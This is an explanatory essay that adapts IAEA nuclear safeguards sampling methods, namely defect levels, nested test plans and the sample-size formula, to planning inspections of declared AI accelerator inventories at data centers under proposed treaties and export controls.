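# Dividing inspection effort between cheap and costly tests: IAEA defect levels applied to AI chip inventories

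## Why inspectors use three kinds of test

Nuclear safeguards are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. In much of this work, a facility lists what it holds and inspectors measure some of it to check the list. They use three kinds of test because no single affordable test would catch every way material can go missing. A quick yes/no check finds an empty container, and a more accurate measurement finds one that is partly empty. Inspectors generally need laboratory analysis to find a container that is one per cent short.

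The same scheme might serve a body that has to check a declared stock of AI accelerators, which are processors built for AI computation, such as data-center GPUs. No such body exists, and there are only proposals for inspecting chips, whereas nuclear inspectors follow settled practice with published definitions.

### Checking a list against a sample

The operator holds the inventory, and the inspectorate checks it. At a nuclear facility, the operator takes stock and draws up an itemised list, and the state sends its own report of the inventory to the IAEA. Inspectors reconcile the two documents and then check the items themselves. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls this a physical inventory verification. An item is the unit that inspectors count and sample, such as a fuel assembly, a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride or a drum of oxide powder. In 2024 the agency carried out more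 than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

Before sampling, the inspectorate sorts the items into strata, which are groups of items similar enough to treat as one population. Fresh fuel might form one stratum and spent fuel another. The sampling arithmetic depends on that similarity. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*, describe the working assumption that every item in a stratum held the same mass of nuclear material before any diversion.

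The inspectorate draws a random sample from each stratum, giving every item in it the same chance of selection. Inspectors measure the sampled items and compare each result with the operator's figure. The sample must be random because an operator who can guess which drums the inspectors will open can leave those alone and falsify the rest.

The simplest way to hide a removal is to take material out of some containers and leave the records unchanged. The records then overstate what is there but remain consistent with each other, so an audit, though cheaper than measurement, would not reveal the removal. The IAEA glossary states that inspectors can find such a removal only by measuring the containers the material came from.

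### Three sizes of defect

The IAEA defines a defect as a statistically significant difference between the amount the operator declared and the amount inspectors measured, meaning a difference larger than measurement error would plausibly produce. Its glossary separates defects into three levels by how much is missing.

In a **gross defect**, all or most of the declared material is missing from the item. A yes/no radiation check is enough to find it. For example, spent reactor fuel under water gives off a blue glow called Cerenkov light, so an inspector above the storage pool can use a viewing device to tell an irradiated assembly from an object that is not fuel. Counting items also belongs at this level, because a missing item is the extreme case of a gross defect.

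In a **partial defect**, only part of the material is missing. A half-empty drum still emits radiation, so it can pass the yes/no check. The inspector therefore has to measure how much material is there, by weighing the drum, counting the neutrons it emits or recording its gamma-ray spectrum. These methods of non-destructive assay leave the item intact. Their accuracy is on the order of a few per cent, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011).

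In a **bias defect**, only a small fraction of an item's material is missing. Inspectors worry that an operator might remove a little at a time over a long period. A method accurate to a few per cent cannot distinguish such a loss from measurement error, so inspectors use destructive analysis. They weigh the item and send a small representative sample to a laboratory, where chemists dissolve it and measure its uranium or plutonium content, typically to better than one per cent.

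Inspectors use this last test sparingly, probably because of cost and delay. In 2009 the IAEA made about 1,983 inspections and analysed 539 destructive samples, roughly one for every four inspections. Non-destructive measurements give a result while the inspectors are still on site, and they generally cost less, as the IAEA's *Non-Destructive Assay*, an early article on the instruments, explained. The third level is defined by its precision, not by where the analysis is done. Samples usually go to a laboratory, but for some uranium samples inspectors can run a destructive analysis at the facility with transportable equipment.

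The glossary gives no percentages for "most", "some fraction" or "small". In *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) note that the three terms usually have only qualitative definitions, and they base their own limits on what each instrument can detect. An inspectorate applying the scheme to another kind of item, such as a server, would have to do the same.

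### Yes/no tests and measurements

Statisticians sort the tests differently, by the kind of answer they give. An attributes test gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a seal shows signs of tampering or whether a drum emits radiation within a specified range. Planners often simplify their calculations by assuming that the results of attributes tests are always correct, although the IAEA allows for a mistake rate in some of them.

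A variables test yields a number on a continuous scale. The inspector weighs the item, or measures the uranium concentration in a sample from it, and checks whether the result differs from the declared value by more than measurement uncertainty can explain.

There is also a hybrid test, which matters most for sampling. The inspector makes a proper measurement but uses it only to decide whether the item passes. The IAEA calls this a variables test in attribute mode. The inspectorate sets a threshold in advance, and if the reported and measured values differ by more than that, it raises an alarm and inspectors look for the cause. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* describes the IAEA's sampling plans as based on item-by-item tests of this kind.

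The threshold depends on how precise the instrument is. Suppose a drum has a declared content of 100 kg and measurement errors are normally distributed. If the instrument has a standard deviation of 3 kg, the threshold must be about 7 kg to limit false alarms to one in a hundred honest drums, a rate the IAEA gives as typical. An alarm is then practically certain if the drum is half empty, but occurs only about one time in twenty if 2 kg is missing. A laboratory method with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg needs a threshold of only about 1.2 kg for the same false alarm rate, and it detects the missing 2 kg about nineteen times in twenty.

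### Drawing a bad item and recognising it

Each of those last figures is an identification probability, which is the chance that an inspector who tests a defective item will find it defective. This chance depends on the instrument and the size of the defect.

The selection probability is the chance that the sample contains at least one defective item. It depends on how many items the stratum holds, how many of them are defective and how many the inspectorate draws. It does not depend on the instruments used.

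The inspectorate cares about the detection probability, which is the chance that the sample includes at least one defective item and the test recognises it. If a stratum contains a single falsified item, this equals the chance that the sample includes the item multiplied by the chance that the test recognises it. For example, if the sample has a 0.9 chance of including the item and the test recognises such items half the time, the detection probability is 0.45. If the sample contains several falsified items, the detection probability is higher than this product because inspectors have more than one chance to recognise a falsified item.

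A verification level is the detection probability an inspectorate aims for. The common levels in IAEA practice are 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) and 0.9 (high). The inspectorate enters the chosen level into a formula that gives the number of items to draw. But the basic formula treats measurement error as negligible, so it counts every defective item drawn as found. The IAEA therefore warns that the detection probability achieved may be lower than the chosen level, because it also depends on the identification probabilities of the methods used.

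When someone reports that an inspection "was done at 90 per cent", the figure may describe only the sampling. Judging the inspection also requires knowing how likely the tests were to recognise a defect of the size that mattered.

### Small removals need many items

An operator who wants to take a given total can take a little from many items or a lot from a few. If the operator takes a little from many, even a small sample will probably include a falsified item, but only a precise test will detect the defect. If the operator empties a few items, even the crudest test can detect the defects, but inspectors need a large sample to have a good chance of including one. It therefore makes sense to use the precise tests on a small sample and the cheap ones on a large sample.

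Krieger and colleagues work through a case that makes this concrete. A pond holds 2,500 spent fuel assemblies from a boiling water reactor. Each has 96 fuel pins and contains on average 2 kg of plutonium. The operator wants 8 kg, the quantity from which, in the IAEA's view, one cannot exclude the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. One pin from each of 384 assemblies would supply it. So would all 96 pins from four assemblies. The inspectorate has three instruments, listed here with the times for an experienced inspector:

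| Instrument | Smallest removal it recognises | Time per assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Improved Cerenkov viewing device | All the pins | 3 seconds |
| Digital Cerenkov viewing device | 30% of the pins | 1 minute |
| Passive gamma emission tomography | 0.38% of the pins, so one pin in 96 | 7 minutes, including placement |

These figures imply that a random sample of 25 assemblies has about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one altered assembly if the operator has taken single pins from 384 of them, but only about a 4 per cent chance if the operator has stripped four. To have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the four stripped assemblies, the inspectorate has to measure nearly 1,100. That would take under an hour with the quickest device and about 128 hours with tomography.

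A clever operator would choose a scheme between these extremes, such as removing 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies. This also yields 8 kg, and 28 pins is just under the 30 per cent that the digital viewing device needs to detect a removal. Only tomography can recognise the defect, and with only 14 defective assemblies to find, 25 tomography measurements give a detection probability of about 13 per cent. The number of precise tests should therefore be based on the largest removal that the next cheaper test would miss, because a plan that seems to include enough tests is usually weakest there.

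The identification figures come from field trials on several fuel types. Krieger and colleagues assume that an instrument detects every defect above its limit and none below it. They also leave out the possibility that an operator replaces stolen pins with dummies that give off a similar signal. Good dummies would lower the identification probability without changing the selection probability.

### Why the method is of interest for AI chips

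Several proposals for international agreements on AI depend on knowing where the chips are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have the parties accept continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests tamper-evident cameras in data centers, like those the IAEA uses, to guard against the diversion of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers the earlier part of a chip's life, with custody records along the supply chain and physical inspections of chip factories that include inventory audits. Cameras and custody records help, but inspectors still have to confirm that the hardware in the racks is the hardware on the list, and with thousands of servers they have to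 do this by sampling.

Checking a chip inventory is the part of AI verification closest to nuclear accounting. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that arms-control inspectors have mostly asked whether a substance is present, whereas the same GPU cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. An inventory check avoids that judgement, because the inspector only has to find out whether the declared accelerators are there and match the operator's description.

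Such checks could also begin before chips have new security features. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes on-site inspection among the methods the United States could put in place within about a year to enforce its export controls.

The main practical objection, which Avellar raises in the same report, is that on-site inspections are effective but take a lot of labour and money, and they suit high-risk exports better than routine use. The US agency in charge, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is short of staff and technology, and Avellar thinks even the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap. Cheaper methods could come first, such as auditor-directed video walkthroughs or estimates of a chip's location from the delay in its replies to trusted servers,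 and an anomaly would then trigger a visit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would likewise limit data-center inspections to the largest clusters, though partly to protect trade secrets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want continuous monitoring as the first layer, backed by inspections.

The objection is valid for the number of visits, but inspectors still need to divide their effort within each visit, and planning the tests well matters more when a visit is expensive. The objection also affects the choice of verification level. If inspectors return every year and draw a fresh sample each time, and the falsification stays in place, five inspections at the low level of 0.2 give a detection probability of about 0.67. For an inspectorate that expects to visit a data center only once, 0.2 would be hard to defend.

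## Defining the inventory, the goal quantity and the defects

An inspectorate has to decide what it is counting and how large a loss it wants to find before it can work out how many servers to check. The inputs to the IAEA's basic formula are the number of items in the stratum, the average amount of material in each item, and the goal quantity (M), which is the smallest total diversion that the inspection should detect. Settled practice supplies these inputs, or a way to get them, for nuclear material but not for accelerators. Someone has to choose them for accelerators, and a different choice can make the inspection many times larger or smaller.

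### The list and the unit of counting

There may be no itemised list of current chip stock to sample from. Avellar points out that US export licences and filings record cumulative shipments, not current stock, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. One class of approved data-center operators must already keep such logs and report twice a year, so there is a precedent for requiring them.

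Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a "hardware inventory report" modelled on the itemised list that nuclear facilities submit. It would cover chips, host processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body can make companies file one. An accelerator check needs only the model, serial number and location of each server and of the accelerators inside it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would require states to register roughly this information, update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice of transfers.

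The inspectorate then chooses whether to count accelerators, servers or racks as items. Many data centers mount eight accelerators in a server and several servers in a rack. The table assumes a site with 100,000 accelerators and four servers to a rack.

| Item | Items at the site | What a powered test of one item interrupts | One missing accelerator, as a share of the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 100,000 | Usually the whole server, so 8 accelerators | 100% |
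| Server | 12,500 | 8 accelerators | 12.5% |
| Rack | 3,125 | 32 accelerators | 3.1% |

Counting single accelerators wastes effort, although it looks the most exact. If inspectors draw 200 accelerators at random from this site, nearly all of them will be in different servers. The operator then has to take almost 200 servers out of service so that inspectors can examine one of the eight accelerators in each. Reading an accelerator's own markings usually means opening the server as well.

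If the rack is the unit of inspection, the population is small, but each test stops more work. One missing accelerator is also a small part of a rack, so inspectors can overlook it unless they check every server. Racks make more sense for hardware such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 accelerators so closely that they work as one machine. Inspectors could also combine the two levels by drawing racks first and then servers within them, as in the IAEA's two-stage sampling plan for items held in containers, such as fuel assemblies in baskets.

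For ordinary eight-accelerator machines, the server is probably the best item. An inspector can read its label from outside, and the operator can shut it down without stopping the servers around it.

### Strata and a common unit

The items in a stratum should all hold the same amount, so servers that differ in accelerator model, number of accelerators or memory belong in different strata. Spares in a storeroom need their own stratum because inspectors cannot test them in the same way as running machines.

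The inventory should also include failed units. The MIRI draft treats broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working chips until officials certify their destruction. Without such a rule, an operator could write accelerators off on paper and move them elsewhere.

An inspectorate needs a common unit to total the inventory of a site with more than one stratum. Nuclear inspectors use kilograms of plutonium or uranium-235. Accelerator models differ widely in speed, so MIRI counts H100-equivalents instead of individual accelerators. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of an Nvidia H100, a common data-center accelerator that performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

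Converting accelerators to H100-equivalents changes how many defective items inspectors have to look for. Suppose the goal quantity is 1,000 H100-equivalents. An operator who takes whole servers would have to remove 125 servers with eight H100s each, but only 63 servers with eight accelerators that are twice as fast. If the inspectorate set its goal at 1,000 accelerators of any kind, it would plan for 125 missing servers in each stratum, and its sample from the faster stratum would be about half the size it should be.

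MIRI considers speed more important than memory overall, but its draft agreement also limits memory, because an operator could otherwise train a prohibited model on many small groups of chips. If an agreement limits memory, an inspectorate could set a second goal quantity in gigabytes and plan for whichever of the two needs the larger sample.

### The significant quantity

The IAEA calls the 8 kg of plutonium in the spent fuel example a significant quantity. The figure allows for the material a weapon-maker would lose in conversion and manufacture, and the IAEA warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The significant quantity of uranium-235 is 25 kg in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon.

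Planners enter one significant quantity into the sampling formula as M. The traditional inspection goal also has a time component, because the IAEA wants to find a diversion before the material can become a weapon. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into finished weapon components takes seven to ten days, while plutonium in spent fuel takes one to three months, so inspectors need to check the metal more often.

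Chips have no agreed counterpart to the 8 kg of plutonium. A bomb needs a certain amount of plutonium however long the builder takes, but a small number of accelerators can do the work of a large number if they run for longer. The number of accelerators that matters also depends on what an agreement prohibits. Inspectors can tolerate the loss of more accelerators under a ban on very large training runs than under a ban on medium-sized runs.

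MIRI's own figures make it possible to see how strongly time affects the answer. Its draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need about two years to get that far, if they worked with 8-bit numbers and reached half their rated speed. That is roughly 11,700 accelerator-days. If an operator has T days before anyone notices the loss, the number of H100s needed to reach the limit is therefore:

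M ≈ 11,700 / T

The operator needs about 130 accelerators to reach the limit in 90 days, but only about 32 to reach it in a year. With 1,000 stolen accelerators, it would take about 12 days. These illustrative calculations use MIRI's assumptions and overstate what the operator could do, since the stolen hardware would have to be housed, powered and networked well enough to keep it as busy as they assume. They still suggest that any goal quantity for accelerators should be set together with how often inspectors will return.

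The goal quantity would also go out of date. MIRI relies on an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a goal quantity of 1,000 would have to fall to about 330 after one year and 110 after two to give the same protection. MIRI would restrict research partly for this reason. Without such restrictions, an inspectorate would have to keep lowering the goal quantity, and its sample sizes would grow each time.

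### Chip thresholds in published proposals

The MIRI draft would require any group of connected or co-located chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or more memory than 16 H100s, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would exceed this threshold.

MIRI gives several reasons for setting the threshold at 16. A group of chips that size would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which makes a prohibited run impractical, and MIRI thinks smaller runs pose little risk as long as research is restricted too. Few private individuals would be affected, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI also thinks a lower threshold would be even harder to enforce, but says it might have to drop to 8. It calls the quantities in its draft best guesses that need further study.

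An inspectorate should not use this number as M in the sampling formula. The threshold determines which groups of chips a state must declare. It was not meant to set the smallest loss that inspectors should find at a site with 100,000 accelerators. If M were 16, the operator could reach it by taking only two servers, and inspectors would have to check more than two-thirds of the site for a 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one of the two gaps.

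Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) comes closer to the concept of a goal quantity. It describes a hypothetical system that would verify that there are not "many" cutting-edge AI chips at undeclared locations, but gives no figure for "many".

Export controls set no training limit from which to derive the goal quantity, M, and in principle a single smuggled accelerator is a violation. Avellar argues that a verification method can be worth having if it makes evasion more costly, even if evasion remains possible. On that view, an inspectorate could set M at the amount that would make a smuggling operation worth its risks. At MIRI's 2025 price, 1,000 H100s would be worth about $31 million, so a goal quantity of 1,000 might well be too high to deter smugglers.

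### Gross, partial and bias defects in a server

The table applies the IAEA's three defect levels to a server that the operator has declared as holding eight accelerators of a particular model. This application is illustrative, and no inspectorate has adopted it.

| Level | Nuclear item | Server | Share of declared capacity missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | All or most of the material is missing | The server is absent, or a non-working replica stands in its place | 100% |
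| Partial | Some of the material is missing | Some accelerators are gone, or a lesser model has replaced some or all of them | 12.5% for each accelerator removed; for replacements it depends on the model |
| Bias | A small fraction of the material is missing | All eight are present but have slightly less memory or computing capacity than declared | A few per cent |

If an operator removes seven of a server's eight accelerators, most of its declared capacity is missing, which the IAEA would call a gross defect. But the server is still in the rack with its real serial number on the front, so an inspector who reads only that number will pass it. It is safer to count any real server with missing parts as a partial defect, so that the plan does not rely on the cheapest test, reading serial numbers, to find it.

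A replica causes a similar problem at the gross level, because a missing server may not leave an empty space. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar, the men allegedly set up non-working server replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

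The IAEA lists several ways to conceal a diversion, including using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another facility for the length of the inspection. It can counter borrowing by inspecting several facilities at once. Servers are easier to move than spent fuel, so an operator with two data centers might try to show inspectors the same machines twice. Relabeling the borrowed servers would get them past a serial number check.

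An inspectorate therefore has to plan for two versions of the gross defect, a missing chip and a replica. It will find a missing chip by visually checking serial numbers, but it may need a powered test to detect a good replica.

### Altered security and monitoring features

Some agreements would require chips to have features such as a mechanism that records their use or reports their location. An operator could disable that mechanism and leave the chip in its rack with its full speed and memory. This defect does not fit into the table because it is a difference in kind rather than amount.

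Baker likewise separates the task of verifying that few chips are at undeclared locations from the task of verifying that few chips at declared locations lack the required features. Baker adds that the number tolerated in each task should be lower than the number the agreement can tolerate overall, so that the two together do not exceed it.

For sampling purposes, the inspectorate could count each altered accelerator as wholly lost to monitoring and set a separate goal quantity for such accelerators. It could then use the same formula, but it should not plan for these defects as if they were small. An alteration may free an entire accelerator from monitoring, so a limited number of altered accelerators could be enough to reach the goal quantity, and a small teardown sample will probably miss them if there are only a few.

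Destructive testing of hardware samples is the most thorough test for an alteration, but also the least ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to verify compliance, describes a four-level framework for AI auditing by Brundage and colleagues. Destructive testing belongs to the highest level, which they do not yet consider technically or organisationally feasible.

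### Where the nuclear analogy weakens

The bias level makes sense for plutonium because small thefts add up. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion, and a gram from each of 8,000 containers is as useful to a weapon-maker as 8 kg from one. But accelerators are mostly diverted whole. If an operator slowed all 100,000 accelerators at a site by 1 per cent, the lost capacity would equal that of 1,000 accelerators, but nobody could use it elsewhere.

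An operator could produce a bias defect by substitution, for instance by replacing 20,000 accelerators with a variant that is 5 per cent slower. The lost capacity would again equal 1,000 accelerators. But the operator would first need 20,000 undeclared accelerators of nearly the same quality, which would already put it far over the goal quantity. I don't expect an inspectorate to find many bias defects in capacity, and it should not spend much of its laboratory budget looking for them. Checking for altered features is a better reason to take accelerators apart.

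Unlike plutonium, an accelerator can also stop working overnight through no fault of the operator, and in a powered test a broken accelerator may look much like a fake. If 1 per cent of an honest operator's 100,000 accelerators are out of order on the day of the inspection, 1,000 will be broken, as many as an operator would have to steal to reach a goal quantity of 1,000. The inspectorate needs a rule, set before the visit, for telling broken accelerators from fakes, and the operator needs to declare broken units before inspectors draw the sample.

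Chips also differ from plutonium in what inspectors can compare them against. Plutonium is the same everywhere, so a laboratory can measure it against standards independent of the operator. To decide whether an accelerator is what the operator says it is, inspectors need a reference specimen they trust to show how a genuine one behaves and, for a teardown, what its silicon looks like. The manufacturer is the obvious supplier, but a state that suspects the manufacturer's home government may not accept its specimens. Baker notes that nuclear arms control offers no obvious precedent for verifying hardware or software in this way.

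Chips are easier to check than plutonium powder in one respect. The powder has no identifier except the label on its container, but each chip can have its own serial number from the factory, so inspectors can ask for a particular accelerator and compare it with supply-chain records.

In both nuclear and AI inspections, inspectors who sample a declared inventory learn nothing about what the operator never declared. Baker found no sign in the public record that any state had tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. The known failures involved secret facilities. Nuclear inspectors can search for those by looking for the particles that uranium enrichment scatters, but Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

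### An illustrative site

The chip examples from here on use one imaginary site with 12,500 servers of eight accelerators each, or 100,000 accelerators. The accelerators are all the same model and each counts as one H100-equivalent, so the site forms a single stratum. The goal quantity is 1,000 accelerators. These numbers are assumptions, and no agreement or agency has adopted them.

A goal of 1,000 accelerators is 1 per cent of the site's inventory, which is lenient by nuclear standards. The spent fuel pond held about 5,000 kg of plutonium, so the 8 kg goal was 0.16 per cent of its inventory. The same share of this site would be 160 accelerators. A goal of 1,000 is also lenient by MIRI's figures, since 1,000 H100s could exceed the proposed training limit in under two weeks.

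There is still an argument for a goal quantity of about this size. MIRI expects that governments could find a hidden data center with 10,000 accelerators fairly easily, but is unsure about one with 1,000. Checking the inventory may therefore be the best chance of noticing that 1,000 accelerators have left a declared site. A lower goal would give more protection but require a larger and more disruptive inspection.

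The operator could take the equivalent of 1,000 accelerators in several ways:

| What the operator does | Servers affected | Capacity missing from each |
|---|---|---|
| Removes whole servers or puts replicas in their place | 125 | 100% |
| Removes four accelerators from each server | 250 | 50% |
| Removes one accelerator from each server | 1,000 | 12.5% |
| Replaces all eight accelerators with a variant that is 5% slower | 2,500 | 5% |

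## Calculating how many items go to each test

Suppose the operator of the illustrative site has emptied 125 of its 12,500 servers, and the inspectorate wants a 90 per cent chance that its random sample will include at least one of them. IAEA planners calculate the sample size needed with a short formula. In a nested sampling plan, which divides a single sample among two or three tests, they use the formula once for each test.

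### The sample-size formula

For each stratum, the IAEA glossary gives the number of items to draw, n, as:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items in the stratum. β is the non-detection probability, the chance of missing a diversion that the inspectorate will accept, so a 90 per cent detection target means a β of 0.1. D is the smallest number of items the operator must falsify to obtain the goal quantity, M. Planners calculate D by dividing M by x, the average content of an item, and rounding up. They also round n up.

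At the illustrative site, M is 1,000 accelerators and x is 8, so D is 125:

n = 12,500 × (1 − 0.1^(1/125)) = 12,500 × 0.018252 = 228.15

The inspectorate draws 229 servers, which is less than 2 per cent of the site.

Rounding D up slightly lowers the number of items to test. The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) has an example with 360 items that each hold 0.375 kg of plutonium. Twenty-one of them hold only 7.875 kg, so an operator who wants 8 kg has to empty 22. The manual uses the unrounded 21.3 and gets 48 items for a 95 per cent target. With D at 22, the formula gives 46.

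The formula comes from the mathematics of sampling without replacement, in which inspectors never draw the same item twice. Suppose they have drawn n items, and take the falsified items one at a time. The chance that a given falsified item lies outside the sample is 1 − n/N. If it does, N − 1 other items remain, n of them in the sample, so the chance that the next falsified item also lies outside is 1 − n/(N − 1). Multiplying the chances for all D falsified items gives the exact probability of missing every one:

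β = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − D + 1))

With ten servers, two of them empty, and a sample of three, this is 7/10 × 6/9, or about 0.47.

The exact expression is hard to solve for n, but when the stratum is large, its factors are nearly equal, so planners replace each with the first, 1 − n/N. That gives β ≈ (1 − n/N)^D, which rearranges into the IAEA formula. In the ten-server example, the approximation gives 0.49 instead of 0.47. It always overstates the chance of missing every defect, so the formula may give a slightly larger sample than necessary, but never one that is too small.

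The excess is small. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, show that the formula exceeds the exact answer by at most three items in all cases relevant to safeguards. Three extra serial numbers cost almost nothing, but three extra laboratory analyses might. For such cases the IAEA manual has a closer approximation:

n = ½ × (1 − β^(1/D)) × (2N − D + 1)

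Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, likewise found that better but still cautious approximations reduce the number of accurate measurements inspectors have to make.

A rule of thumb for quickly checking an inspection plan is that n is roughly 2.3 × N/D for a 90 per cent target, 0.7 × N/D for 50 per cent and 0.22 × N/D for 20 per cent. The sample size therefore depends on the share of items falsified. If the operator has to falsify 1 per cent of the servers, the inspectorate needs to test about 230 of them for a 90 per cent target, whether the site has 12,500 or 125,000. But if the goal quantity stays at 1,000 accelerators, a site ten times larger needs a sample ten times larger.

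The IAEA manual also derives nearly the same rule from game theory. In the game, an operator chooses which items to falsify to maximize the chance of escaping detection, and an inspectorate chooses its sample sizes to minimize that chance. For the largest sample in the manual's worked example, this approach gives 479 items, compared with 470 from the standard formula.

All these figures assume that finding one falsified item counts as a detection. The manual adopts this rule because it keeps the sample small. If the inspectorate reacted only to two or more falsified servers, it would have to draw about 385 servers at the illustrative site instead of 229.

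### Building a nested plan

The formula treats every falsified item in the sample as detected, so planners who build a nested plan have to work out how large a removal each test can miss. They also assume that the operator falsifies every affected item by the same amount (the equal-diversion assumption), although an operator can depart from this, as a later section explains. As in the spent fuel example, the largest removal that the next cheaper test misses determines how many expensive tests are needed.

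The IAEA manual works through an example with two tests. A fuel plant has 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium, the goal quantity is 1,500 kg, and β is 0.05. An operator would have to empty 75 containers to get 1,500 kg, so inspectors have to run the quick check on 470. The quick check misses removals of up to a fifth of a container, or 4 kg. An operator taking 4 kg from each container would need 375, so inspectors have to measure 96 accurately.

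In a nested plan, the 96 containers that inspectors measure accurately count towards the 470 to be checked, because an accurate measurement also exposes an empty container. Inspectors give the other 374 only the quick check.

The calculation for three tests has three steps:

1. Find the largest removal that the middle test misses. Divide M by it to get D, and apply the formula. The result is the number of items for the costliest test.
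2. Find the largest removal that the cheapest test misses, and repeat the calculation. The result is the number of items for the two costlier tests together. Subtract the number from step 1 to get the number for the middle test.
3. Repeat the calculation for total removal, so that D is M/x. The result is the number of items for all three tests together. Subtract the number from step 2 to get the number for the cheapest test.

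*An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, describes the same progression of increasingly sensitive measurements on smaller samples. Krieger and colleagues prove that, under the equal-diversion assumption, the order in which inspectors draw samples for the different tests does not affect the detection probability. Inspectors can therefore draw the whole sample at once and then assign the tests at random.

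How many items go to each test depends heavily on where planners set the tests' limits. The IAEA manual sets them cautiously. Under its rules, planners assume that a quick instrument with a standard deviation of 5 per cent misses any removal below four times that, or 20 per cent, although it would catch many of them. In one quick check without an instrument, the inspector tips a container to feel whether it weighs about the right amount, and planners assume that this misses any removal of up to half the contents. This caution can waste some accurate measurements, but a limit set too low would leave a range of removals that no test covers adequately.

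### The spent fuel pond

Krieger and colleagues apply this method to the pond of 2,500 spent fuel assemblies described earlier, with a target of 90 per cent. The quickest of their three instruments, the improved Cerenkov viewing device, detects only the loss of all 96 pins. The digital device misses removals of up to 28 pins, and tomography detects the loss of even one.

| Tests that can recognise the removal | Largest removal they have to cover | Assemblies falsified (D) | Assemblies to draw |
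|---|---|---|---|
| Tomography only | 28 pins | 14 | 380 |
| Tomography and the digital device | 95 pins | 5 | 923 |
| All three | 96 pins | 4 | 1,095 |

Tomography therefore gets 380 assemblies, the digital device gets 923 − 380 = 543, and the quick device gets 1,095 − 923 = 172. With the exact probabilities, one fewer tomography measurement is enough, so the final plan is 379 assemblies for tomography, 543 for the digital device and 172 for the quick device.

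An experienced inspector would need about 53 hours of measurement time: 44 for tomography, 9 for the digital device, and less than 9 minutes for the quick device. That is far less than the 128 hours that tomography alone would take, but Krieger and colleagues still call it unrealistic. They report that the digital device has recently needed closer to two minutes per assembly, which would raise the total to about 62 hours.

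A second example from the same paper shows how much a test of middling precision is worth. The pond has 2,000 assemblies with 4 kg of plutonium in each, and the target is again 90 per cent. Inspectors have tomography and one of the two viewing devices:

| Second instrument | Assemblies for that instrument | Assemblies for tomography | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Cerenkov viewing device | 296 | 1,072 | 125 hours |
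| Digital Cerenkov viewing device | 808 | 560 | 79 hours |

The times follow from the measurement times above. The digital device is 20 times slower than the improved one, but using it makes the inspection over a third shorter because tomography then has to cover only removals of up to 28 pins. If inspectors have only the improved device, tomography has to cover every removal from 1 pin to 95.

Sometimes the plan omits the cheapest test. Krieger and colleagues consider a pond of 500 assemblies from a pressurised water reactor, each with 250 pins and 9 kg of plutonium. The operator needs only one assembly, since removing all but one of its pins still yields more than 8 kg. The quick device would miss that, so it adds nothing. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, the plan is to test 231 assemblies with the digital device and 219 with tomography. That is 90 per cent of the pond, because if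 only one item is false, inspectors must draw 90 per cent of the items to have a 90 per cent chance of drawing it.

### Sample sizes for the illustrative site

The same steps give a plan for inspecting 12,500 servers, each with eight accelerators, using three tests: serial-number sighting, a powered functional test and a laboratory teardown. In this illustration, the functional test misses shortfalls of up to 10 per cent of a server's declared capacity, and the teardown detects any falsification. No published trial supports these assumptions, and an inspectorate would have to replace them with measured limits.

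An operator who takes 10 per cent of each server, or 0.8 of an accelerator, has to falsify 1,000 / 0.8 = 1,250 servers. The formula gives 12,500 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,250)) = 23.005, which rounds up to 24 teardowns. An operator who removes all eight accelerators from each server has to falsify only 125 servers, which requires a sample of 229, as before.

The number of the other 205 servers that need a functional test depends on how many missing accelerators an inspector could overlook when sighting a server. An inspector who reads only the label on the front will not notice if seven of the eight accelerators are gone. One who looks inside might notice if more than half are missing, and one who counts carefully might overlook only a single missing accelerator.

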